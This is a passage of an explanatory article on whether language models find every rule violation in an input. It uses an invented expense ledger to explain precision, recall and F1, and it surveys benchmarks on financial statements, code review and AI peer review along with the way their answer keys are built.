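# Diagnostic completeness: testing whether language models find every violation in an input

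## Finding one error and finding all of them

Diagnostic completeness is the ability of a checker, human or machine, to report every violation in an input, attribute each to the right rule and place, and add none that is absent. A violation is one breach of one stated rule at one place. The input might be a company's accounts, a program, a scientific paper or the transcript of a conversation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of this checking, and a model can correctly report that a document contains violations while missing most of them. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, March 2026), a test on financial statements, uses the phrase "diagnostic completeness" for this kind of exhaustive rule-checking. Since at least the 1980s, people who search large document collections have likewise asked what their searches miss.

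### An expense ledger with five violations

Take an invented expense ledger for June 2026. It has ten records, one per claim, and four rules apply to every record:

- R1: the total equals net plus tax.
- R2: any claim over 100 has a receipt.
- R3: the approver is not the claimant.
- R4: the date falls in the period, here June.

| Record | Date | Claimant | Approver | Net | Tax | Total | Receipt | Rules broken | Model's report |
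|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 June | Adams | Brook | 40 | 8 | 48 | no | | |
| 2 | 3 June | Chen | Brook | 60 | 12 | 82 | yes | R1 | R1 |
| 3 | 5 June | Adams | Diaz | 150 | 30 | 180 | yes | | |
| 4 | 9 June | Evans | Brook | 25 | 5 | 30 | no | | |
| 5 | 11 June | Diaz | Diaz | 200 | 40 | 240 | no | R2, R3 | R2 |
| 6 | 12 June | Chen | Brook | 80 | 16 | 96 | no | | |
| 7 | 16 June | Evans | Diaz | 120 | 24 | 154 | yes | R1 | |
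| 8 | 18 June | Adams | Brook | 95 | 19 | 114 | yes | | R1 |
| 9 | 2 July | Chen | Diaz | 50 | 10 | 60 | no | R4 | |
| 10 | 26 June | Evans | Brook | 70 | 14 | 84 | yes | | |

A model receives the ledger and the rules and reports three violations: R1 in record 2, R2 in record 5 and R1 in record 8. The first two are real, but the third is not, because record 8 adds up correctly (95 and 19 make 114). The model also misses three violations: Diaz's approval of Diaz's own claim in record 5, the wrong total in record 7 and the July date in record 9. The self-approval is probably the most serious of the five actual violations, and it is in a record that the model flagged for a different one. The model's answer would still be correct if the only question were whether the ledger contains any violation.

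The yes/no question is easier partly because detecting any one violation is enough to answer it correctly. If a model has a 40% chance of detecting each of five violations, independently of the others, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting at least one but only about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of detecting all five. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misses one wrong total may well miss the next, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a model with a modest detection rate can score very well on the yes/no question and produce almost no complete reports.

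### Detection, identification and localisation

Detection means deciding whether an input contains any violation. The model passes this test on the ledger, and it would have passed even if it had flagged only record 2.

Identification means naming the rules that the input violates. The ledger breaks all four rules, and the model names two of them, R1 and R2. Its mistake about record 8 does not count against it here, because the ledger does break R1 elsewhere. Overlooking record 7 does not count against it either, for the same reason.

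Localisation means saying where in the input each violation lies. Researchers have to choose the unit of location, which is a row in the ledger and, in other tests, a line of code, a turn in a conversation or a company's whole financial statement. In the ledger, the model points to rows 2, 5 and 8, while the violations lie in rows 2, 5, 7 and 9. Even a correct location is not much help unless the model also says which rule was broken. An employee who hears only that row 5 is faulty may attach the missing receipt and send the claim back with Diaz's approval still on it.

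Results at these levels can differ widely. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) covers C code that yields many different products, depending on which options a developer switches on. A fault may stop only some of those products from compiling. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B detected at least 95% of the faults in each of three categories of compilation error. When the model listed affected products one by one, 93.5% of the products on its lists were affected, but the lists covered only 29.5% of all the affected products. They matched the compiler's own list exactly for 48.4% of the test programs. The coverage figure is lower because it pools products across programs, so programs with very many affected products dominate it. Some answers specified only a few options and so described a whole group of products. With those answers included,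 coverage rose to 52.1% and the share of correct entries fell to 84.7%.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and false alarms

To score a report, researchers compare it with an answer key, which lists the violations in the input. The "Rules broken" column of the ledger is one example. Researchers often create the key by seeding violations, which means putting errors into an input on purpose, so they know where each error is and which rule it breaks. They also need clean inputs, which contain no violations, to measure how often a model reports a violation that isn't there. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took this approach with 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. The AI reviewers read four copies of each paper, three with a few seeded errors and one with none. Since a real paper may have faults of its own, the researchers also checked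 whether complaints about the unaltered copy were justified.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, so it depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If the model decides only whether the ledger contains a violation, it makes one decision and scores 100%. If it decides whether each record is faulty, it is right about seven of the ten records and scores 70%. If it decides whether each record breaks each rule, it makes 40 decisions, gets four wrong and scores 90%. A program that never reported anything would score almost as well, 87.5%, because 35 of the 40 combinations contain no violation. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page for developers, gives the more extreme example of a model that always answers "negative" when 1% of cases are positive. That model is 99% accurate but useless. Google therefore advises developers to avoid accuracy when one class is much rarer than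 the other, as violations are in most documents worth checking.

Precision is the share of reported violations that are real. The model reported three violations, and two are real, so its precision is 67%. Recall is the share of real violations that the model reported, which is two of five, or 40%. Neither number means much alone. A model that reported every record as breaking every rule would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 12.5%.

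The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that a model says contain a violation. Measuring it requires a set of clean ledgers, and this ledger contains violations. If the model flagged 3 out of 20 clean ledgers, its false-alarm rate would be 15%. The violation it wrongly reported in record 8 lowers its precision instead.

### Why missed violations go unnoticed

A reader can test the precision of the model's report by checking each finding. For record 8, they add two numbers and strike out the finding. But nothing in the report points them to record 7 or record 9, so the only sure way to learn about those is to check the whole ledger again.

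*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI tools summarise patients' records, omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations (claims that the patient's data do not support). A doctor can check a doubtful claim by following a link to the source note, but finding an omission requires reading the full record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The lead author is interviewing clinicians about these tools. All eight so far had brought up hallucinations, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked. Eight is a small sample, and Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of the harm that omissions cause, partly because recall is so hard to measure.

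The classic demonstration is Blair and Maron's (1985) *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, which tested STAIRS, an IBM search system, on just under 40,000 documents that lawyers needed to defend a large company in a lawsuit. The lawyers insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and paralegals refined each search until a lawyer declared in writing that the result was good enough. Over 40 requests, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. To estimate recall, Blair and Maron drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved collection most likely to hold relevant documents, and the lawyers judged these without knowing where they came from. The samples did not cover the whole collection, so the 20% is an upper bound. The lawyers' confidence is understandable, since during the searches they saw only the documents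 the system had found, most of which were relevant.

A language model can leave its user in the same position. In autumn 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, a table of data that a researcher had extracted from ten sources. They had put 39 deliberate errors in the table, and the model found two. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates, missed columns and rows whose contents the researchers had swapped, and cited page numbers to support false entries. A user who had only the model's commentary would have concluded that the table was sound. The researchers were trying a quick and deliberately naive method, with several documents in each prompt, so careful prompting might well have done better even then.

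### When a full list matters and when it does not

Auditors have perhaps the clearest need for completeness. *AS 2810* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company audits, requires an auditor to accumulate all the misstatements found except clearly trivial ones. The auditor then judges whether the uncorrected ones, individually or in combination, are material, meaning important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Small errors can therefore be material together. Records 2 and 7 of the ledger each overstate a total by 10, so a checker who finds only the error in record 2 reports half the overstatement. The PCAOB also forbids auditors to assume that an error is isolated, so each error they find is a reason to ask whether there are more.

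In code review, a second developer or a program checks a proposed change before it is accepted, and any defect the reviewer misses may reach the product. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI review systems on 174 past changes, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. Of the comments Google's Gemini Code Assist wrote, 78.0% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and set up to criticise and revise their own reviews, found about a third. Because the answer key lists one defect per change, these figures measure the chance of catching a particular defect and don't show how many others went unreported. Even so, a team that judged Gemini Code Assist by reading its comments would probably overestimate how much it finds, much as the lawyers did with STAIRS.

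Authors and editors who check a paper before publication want the whole list too, since any error they miss will reach readers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, which Litvak ran in June 2026, caught 71 of them, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in all, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Many of the other comments may be fair criticism of flaws that the papers already had, but Litvak did not check them, so GPT-5.5's precision is unknown.

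AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also produce work that needs review. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) deals with setups where one model drafts code and another inspects it, much as a second engineer in a human team decides whether to ship a change, edit it lightly or reject it. Those decisions require different amounts of diagnosis. A reviewer can reject a change after finding one serious fault, but needs a complete list of faults to edit it, because any fault missing from the list stays in the code. To ship the change, the reviewer needs a reliable finding that nothing is wrong.

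A yes/no answer is enough, then, when any violation leads to the same action. If the company sends every faulty ledger back to be redone from scratch, finding the violation in record 2 is enough, and a recall of 40% does no harm. Such a company should care about detection, especially on ledgers with a single violation, and about the false-alarm rate, since every false alarm sends good work back. A yes/no answer is not enough if staff repair only what the model listed and then resubmit. The resubmitted ledger still contains the three missed violations, and the model now has fewer chances to find one.

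People may also check less thoroughly when they only need a yes/no answer. According to the review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, radiologists noticed in the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image led them to miss others, and they attributed this to stopping early. A radiologist who only needs to separate abnormal images from normal ones can stop at the first abnormality. Later tests of that explanation gave mixed results. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 volunteers to find every faint face hidden in photographs of forests. The volunteers found 58.3% of the hard-to-see faces when each was alone in its picture, and 48.1% when an easy one was also present; for 18 radiologists the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. Volunteers stopped searching after about 13 seconds when they had found only the easy face, and after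 more than 16 seconds when they had missed a lone hard face. Experiments on people cannot show whether language models miss further violations for a similar reason.

Some readers do not want a list of every error. An author with one afternoon left to revise could reasonably prefer the five worst problems to a list of fifty. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested paper-review tools that give only the five to ten most important comments per paper, and they caution that measuring recall on planted errors may undervalue such tools.

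## Building test inputs whose violations are all known

If an answer key lists something that isn't a violation, a model that rightly ignores it gets a lower recall score. If the key omits a real violation, a model that reports it gets a lower precision score. How often each mistake happens depends on how the key is made. A researcher can use a program to insert violations into a clean input, have a language model write the errors, keep only the errors that another model overlooks, or collect errors that people have found in real documents.

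### Edits made by a program

This method needs rules that a computer can check. For the expense ledger, a researcher would write one validator per rule, such as a function that adds net and tax and compares the sum with the total. A ledger whose records all pass all four validators is a clean input. A program then picks a record and a rule, changes a value so that the rule fails, and logs the record, the rule, and the old and new values. The validators then run again to confirm the failure. FinRule-Bench, Malarkkan and colleagues' test on financial statements, gets its answer key from validators of this kind.

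If the validators are correct, the key lists every violation of the rules they check and nothing else. The input may still have faults that no validator covers. A program's edits can also look unlike human mistakes. A clerk might swap two digits, while a program that adds 0.5% to a figure can leave stray decimals in a column of whole numbers. A model can then get credit for flagging the decimals without checking any sum.

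### A test on the accounts of 43 companies

Panda (2026) encountered and measured this problem in *FINVERBENCH*, a May 2026 test covering the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements that large American companies file with the securities regulator. Panda started with 50 companies and kept 43, excluding those whose filings used unusual formats or lacked important lines. To make an altered copy, a program picks one figure, raises or lowers it by 0.5% to 20%, and records the change. Some edits break a sum within a statement, some create a mismatch between two statements or two years, and some simply shift a single value.

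The models received a sample of 108 cases, 43 clean and 65 altered. Panda then removed three of the altered cases because the changed figure was in the underlying data but not in the text the models saw. That text was identical to the clean version, so "no error" was the right answer but would have counted as a miss. With the three cases left in, a model that judged every visible figure perfectly would score 62 out of 65 (95%) on the altered cases, while a model that flagged everything would score 100%. In the full collection, 119 of the 1,985 cases have hidden changes of this kind.

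Panda tried fifteen models and obtained fourteen complete runs.

| Model | Altered statements flagged (of 62) | Clean statements flagged (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |

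Nine of the fourteen models raised false alarms on at least 95% of the clean statements. Seven gave the same answer to every case, so their answers carried no information, but they would look perfect if tested only on the altered statements. The clean statements are needed to tell them apart from Claude Sonnet 4.

In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 found a real gap between figures but mistook it for an error. The gap came from lines that the simplified statements left out. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference was assets that the text did not list. Panda's prompt may have encouraged this, because it gave the models a checklist of simplified sums. Panda also wrote a version with a warning about missing lines but has not compared the models on it, so the false-alarm rates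 in the table may not hold under other prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

The stray decimals made the errors easier to detect for two of the three models tested with rounded figures. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement otherwise in whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, the share of errors that Claude Sonnet 4 detected fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B's share fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed the same. Panda doesn't report results with rounded figures for any other models.

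Even the 79% is hard to interpret, because some of the altered figures may not contradict anything the reader can see. Panda confirmed that each edit changed one figure by the right amount, but not that the visible figures were enough to prove the changed figure wrong. A program that checked 15 accounting relationships flagged only 32 of the 62 altered statements. A version with 30 relationships caught every error in the full collection, but it also flagged every clean statement. Some of the added relationships hold only when a statement lists all its lines.

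Each altered statement contains a single seeded error, so the test cannot measure completeness. A model that stops at the first error it finds would score as well as one that reads to the end.

### Several edits in one input

Putting several errors into one input is harder because edits can interact. In record 6 of the ledger, net is 80, tax is 16, the total is 96 and there is no receipt. Suppose a program changes the total to 106 to break R1, the rule about sums. The claim is now over 100, so it also breaks R2, the rule about receipts. An answer key copied from the program's log would list only R1, so a model that correctly reported both violations would score lower on precision.

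An edit can also cancel a violation. Record 5 is a claim for 240 without a receipt. If a later edit drops the final zero, the total becomes 24, which is wrong but small enough not to need a receipt. The log still lists the missing receipt as a violation, so a model that correctly doesn't report it gets a lower recall score.

Statistics offices face this difficulty when they clean survey data. Massoli (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, gives the example of a household that reports a housing allowance larger than its housing costs, which a rule forbids. If "yes, we received an allowance" is changed to "no", that rule no longer applies, but another now requires the household to leave the amount blank. Massoli therefore rechecks the whole record after every change, including against rules that did not apply before. Someone building a test can likewise make all the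 edits, run every validator on the finished input, and write the key from the validators' results instead of the log.

Two violations can also share a cause. Changing 96 to 106 in record 6 breaks two rules, and correcting one number repairs both. If a violation is one breach of one rule at one place, the answer key should list two. A model that reports only the wrong total then gets half marks, although its report is enough to fix the record. Researchers could reasonably count causes instead, but then they must not penalise a model that lists both consequences. If they note which edit caused each violation, they can score the same report either way.

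No program can recheck a whole scientific paper for errors of reasoning, so researchers who seed errors in papers try to keep the errors apart. The procedure in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* rejects any edit that overlaps an earlier one. Zubeldia and colleagues spread twelve errors over three copies of each paper, usually four in each copy. They found that a model's chance of detecting an error did not measurably depend on how blatant the other errors in the same copy were. Testing whether the mere presence of other errors matters would have required copies with only one error.

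### Errors written by a language model

A simple program can't check for a flawed proof or a badly designed experiment, so researchers often have a language model write such errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* describes a typical procedure. A program extracts equations, claims and descriptions of experiments from a paper. Gemini 3 Flash chooses some of them, rewrites each to contain an error, and explains what is wrong. Another program removes edits that change nothing or damage the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses a checklist to remove edits that look like typos or are not errors, and the remaining edits go into the paper.

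The researchers know exactly what changed and where, but not whether every change made the paper wrong. When they checked 40 of the surviving edits by hand, they judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial of AI reviewing at the AAAI-26 conference, two people inspected 35 model-written errors. They agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should raise and that nine were too minor to mention.

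Doubtful items of this kind lower recall. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the open-source reviewing system OpenAIReview found 71.6% of the seeded errors when it ran on GPT-5.5. If the hand-checked sample is representative and the system missed all the invalid and ambiguous edits, it found about 87% of the valid ones. Recall may also be biased upward, because a language model may tend to write errors that other language models notice more easily than the mistakes scientists make.

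Litvak planted errors in psychology papers with Claude's help and found the first set far too easy for the models. Later versions included deletions, such as removing the sentence that explains how the main outcome was calculated. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Deletions may be harder to find because they leave nothing false on the page, but it is also less certain that a missing detail is an error. Litvak revised the set until it was difficult enough, so a recall of 71% depends partly on when the revisions stopped.

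Researchers can avoid some doubtful items by writing the errors themselves. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) inserted 90 errors into papers that members of the team had co-written, so they were well placed to know what was wrong. This takes more work than the automated approach, which *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) also applies to code, using files with up to nine flaws each. Newly written errors have an advantage over famous mistakes because a reviewing system with internet access cannot look them up (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026).

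### Errors kept because a judge missed them

Another way to get harder errors is to generate many and keep only those that a model fails to detect. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations between customers and a service agent. A language model rewrites one of the agent's instructions to conflict with company rules, which changes the agent's reply. A "content judge" compares the old and new replies to check whether the agent's behaviour changed. A "compliance judge" reads the new reply alongside the original rule and looks for a violation. The researchers keep a rewrite only if the content judge confirms a change and the compliance judge finds no violation. If no rewrite passes, a model revises them, for up to three rounds.

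Every violation in such a test is one that at least one model missed, so recall is likely to be lower than on ordinary violations, especially for the compliance judge and models that resemble it. The scores can help compare other models, but they do not estimate how many violations a model would miss in everyday use.

The filter also raises the share of mistakes in the key. Suppose a model writes 90 violations and 10 harmless edits, and the judge catches 80% of the violations and never objects to a harmless edit. The filter keeps the 18 violations the judge missed and all 10 harmless edits, so the share of harmless edits rises from 10% to 36%. A content judge removes some of these, but a change in behaviour is not always a violation. For example, Yang and colleagues mention a rule that allows at most three options. An agent who now offers exactly two behaves differently but still obeys the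 rule. They instruct the generating model to avoid such cases, which probably helps, though an instruction is weaker protection than a validator.

### Real errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test in which all the errors are real. The researchers collected papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server and papers that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. GPT-4o selected criticisms that named a specific place in the paper and that a reader could check without outside material. To reduce the chance that models had already seen the papers, the researchers kept only those published from 2024 on. They then discarded every case in which the authors had not admitted the mistake, and human annotators checked the remaining 91 errors in 83 papers.

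These errors were serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction, and few seeded errors are that serious. But the key contains only errors that somebody noticed and the authors conceded, so it probably has too few subtle or disputed ones. *FLAWS* (2025), a test with seeded errors, adds that retraction notes are often vague and that withdrawn papers may have other errors too. SPOT is also a weak test of completeness, because 76 of its 83 papers have only one listed error.

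OpenAI's o3 had the best results on SPOT in 2025, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 89.7% with the same model by dividing each paper into parts, using more computation on the difficult parts and combining the results.

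The rise from 21.1% overstates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original grading was stricter. The 21.1% also covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, of which o3 found none in four attempts. On equations and proofs, o3 found 62.6% within four attempts. PAT's result is still well above that, but there is no precision figure for it. In surveys of authors who had tried earlier versions on their own papers, 55.8% of respondents at one conference and 64.8% at another rated the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

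Tests with seeded errors give a broader view of recent systems:

| Test | Errors | System | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors, several fields | o3 (April 2025) | 21.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | the same 29 | PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 hand-written errors, AI papers | checker built on GPT-5 | 60.0% |
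| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | model-written errors, 24 papers from eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 model-written errors, astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 61.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 model-written errors, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |

The choice of test and prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the proof errors from SPOT and 42 of Litvak's 100. On the astrophysics papers, it found 11.9% when Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, and 37.3% when they used 978 lines of instructions. GPT-5.5 did better on the machine-learning papers than on the astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that models know the machine-learning literature better, and they note that more of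 the citation errors in those papers were detectable from general knowledge. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine-learning ones, so some of the difference may come from which model wrote the errors.

### Real errors missing from the key

Seeding errors in a published paper gives a complete answer key only if the paper had no errors already, and few papers are error-free. Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. The researchers examined 316 reported mistakes from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as typos in formulas. Since the checker found only 60% of the errors the team had planted, the papers probably also contain mistakes it missed.

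An incomplete key can make precision look much lower than it is. If a report has ten findings, of which four match the key, four are real errors missing from the key and two are wrong, its true precision is 80% but its measured precision is 40%. Son and colleagues treated SPOT's key as complete when scoring models. Their case studies suggested that models very rarely found real errors outside the key, which may well have been true of the models of early 2025, but the 6.1% precision is still best read as a lower bound. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which uses 150 planted errors, also counts a correct report of a defect that was there before the planting as a false positive.

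Other papers do not report precision. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), on code review, omits it because a comment outside the answer key may still be valid. This avoids penalizing models for valid comments, but it also lets a system raise its recall without penalty by commenting on everything.

Zubeldia and colleagues found a better compromise in their unaltered copies. A panel of language models, helped by programs for the mathematics and the numbers, judged whether each criticism of those copies was clearly false. For most systems, the panel judged fewer than 10% of the criticisms clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, the panel rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are shares of criticisms, whereas Panda's false-alarm rates are shares of clean inputs. That measure would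 mean little here because the papers are rarely clean.

Without such checks, a high rate of reported errors is impossible to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models flagged most of the articles they read from eight journals as containing "clear errors". The models may have been as indiscriminate as GPT-5.5 was with the company accounts, or many of the articles may have had errors. Someone would have to check the individual reported errors to find out which.

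Answer keys for code have the same problem. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which lists 136 known issues in 50 proposed changes, researchers looked for additional issues on which at least three independent families of tools agreed. Agreement is only suggestive, since the tools may make the same mistake. A key extended this way also still omits any issue that every tool missed, so recall may look better than it is. Six of the listed issues were missed by all 20 tools, and the researchers suspect that some of these do not belong in the key.

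Taking the key from a single tool is even riskier. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) uses the findings of the security scanner Snyk Code as the key, so Snyk Code has 100% recall by construction, and a real vulnerability that only a language model finds counts as an unmatched report. *PROBE* (2026) instead uses bugs from the history of real software, and GPT-5.6 Terra tries to disprove each record before it enters the test. This check guards against false entries but not missing ones. The main finding of *PROBE* is that leading coding agents find different bugs from those that maintainers fix.

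## How a set of reported violations is scored

The report on the expense ledger can earn anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the formula. Every formula starts from the same comparison with the answer key. Ten records and four rules make 40 record-rule pairs, and each pair falls into one of four groups:

- True positives (TP) are violations that the model reported. There are 2.
- False positives (FP) are reported violations that don't exist. There is 1.
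- False negatives (FN) are violations that the model missed. There are 3.
- True negatives (TN) are pairs with no violation and no report. There are 34.

The table shows scores for the model's report and for two reports that anyone could write without reading the ledger: a blank one, and one that lists all 40 pairs.

| Score | Formula | Model's report | Blank report | All 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
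| Yes/no detection | right answer to "any violation?" | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy over pairs | (TP + TN) / 40 | 90% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Hamming loss (lower is better) | (FP + FN) / 40 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Records rightly flagged or left alone | right records / 10 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Records with exactly the right rules | right records / 10 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% | undefined | 12.5% |
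| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Jaccard overlap | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Recall averaged over the four rules | sum of the four recalls / 4 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| Count error | number reported − number present | −2 | −5 | +35 |
| Exact match | 1 if FP and FN are both 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that always answers "yes" gets full marks for detection on any set of faulty ledgers. Seven of the models that Panda tested would also have gotten full marks if the test had included no clean accounts.

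### Scores that count the pairs where nothing is wrong

Accuracy over pairs mostly reflects how few violations the ledger has, and adding rules that no record breaks raises it further. If the company adopted six such rules, the same three findings would score 96% and a blank report 95%.

Hamming loss is the share of pairs that the model gets wrong, or one minus the accuracy. Researchers use it in multi-label classification, where an item can have any number of labels. Hamming loss has the same weakness as accuracy. *Ensemble Methods for Multi-label Classification* (2013) reports that an algorithm can have similar Hamming losses on two datasets while its average overlap with the true labels is about 30% on one and above 70% on the other.

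In *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification Performance*, Su, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to label short texts with any of 28 emotions. Its accuracy per label was about 96.6%, but it got the whole set of labels right for only about 31% of texts. Most texts in their data have one or two labels, so a program that never reported an emotion would have had an accuracy per label of about 95%. When they tuned the network's thresholds to improve F1, its accuracy per label fell to about 94.6%, slightly below that of a program that never reported an emotion.

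Scoring whole records reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The model's report has exactly the right rules for six of the ten records, and so does the blank report. Unlike the blank report, the model gets record 2 right, because it noticed that the total is wrong, but it gets record 8 wrong, because it reported an error that isn't there. This score matters because some tests require a diagnosis of each record. In the hardest task of FinRule-Bench, for instance, Malarkkan and colleagues ask whether each company's statement has any violation and, if so, which rules it breaks.

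Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, met the same difficulty with posts that break either one community rule or none. One of their datasets pairs each violating comment with an acceptable one, so a system that always answered "no rules broken" would be exactly right half the time. They therefore also report the share of violating comments for which the system names the right rule and the share of acceptable comments it does not flag. For the ledger, the equivalent figures are one of four faulty records (25%) and five of six clean ones (83%), which are much more informative than the 60%.

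### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall both ignore true negatives, so adding rules that no record breaks doesn't inflate either score. But a model can maximise recall by reporting every possible violation, or get 100% precision by reporting only the wrong total in record 2.

Precision has nevertheless been popular for judging long answers. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, point out that such scoring can't reveal omissions. Some researchers have tried to fix this by dividing the number of correct facts by a fixed target, with a maximum score of 1. If the target were two, the ledger report would get full marks. Dejl and colleagues instead have a language model list the relevant facts an answer covers and those it misses, then divide the number covered by the total. This gives recall against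 that list.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It gives misses and false findings equal weight. A report with three of the five violations and four false findings would also score 0.50, though many auditors would prefer it to the model's report. Jaccard overlap uses the same three counts and always ranks two reports on the same input in the same order as F1, so it adds little for a single ledger.

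Random guessing earns a higher expected F1 the more findings it includes. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a system that can't tell one item from another maximises its expected F1 by reporting every item. If a program picks *c* of the 40 pairs at random, and five of the 40 are violations, it can expect *c*/8 true positives. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of reported and real violations, so expected F1 is (*c*/4) / (*c* + 5), which rises with *c*. Reporting three random pairs scores 0.09 on average, while reporting all 40 scores 0.22.

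The same mathematics applies to systems that do have information. Lipton and colleagues show that, to maximize F1, a system with accurate probabilities should report any finding whose probability exceeds half of the highest F1 it can reach. If that highest F1 is 0.50, the system should report anything with more than a 25% chance of being real. A developer who tunes a checker for F1 will therefore often include findings that are more likely false than true. That may be sensible if false findings are easy to dismiss, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

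Some researchers prefer F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. With F2, the model's report scores 0.43 and the list of all 40 pairs scores 0.42, so in this example checking the ledger scores almost the same as listing every pair without reading it.

These scores can also rank real models differently. In *SATA-BENCH*, a June 2025 test of "select all that apply" questions, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 1,604 questions with at least two correct options each. Newer models have since replaced all of them, but the pattern is instructive:

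| Model | Precision | Recall | Jaccard overlap | Exact match | Mean count error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.5% | 81.2% | 73.9% | 41.8% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 40.5% | −0.04 |
| Grok 3 Think | 83.9% | 86.3% | 74.4% | 39.7% | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.6% | 60.6% | 55.6% | 17.9% | −1.12 |

Of the 27 models, o3 scores highest on exact match, GPT-4.1 on overlap, Grok 3 Think on recall, and Llama 3.1 70B on precision (tied with Llama 3.2 90B). A user who checked only whether the selected options were right would think Llama 3.1 70B the best of these four, although it tends to select too few options.

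### Averaging over rules and records

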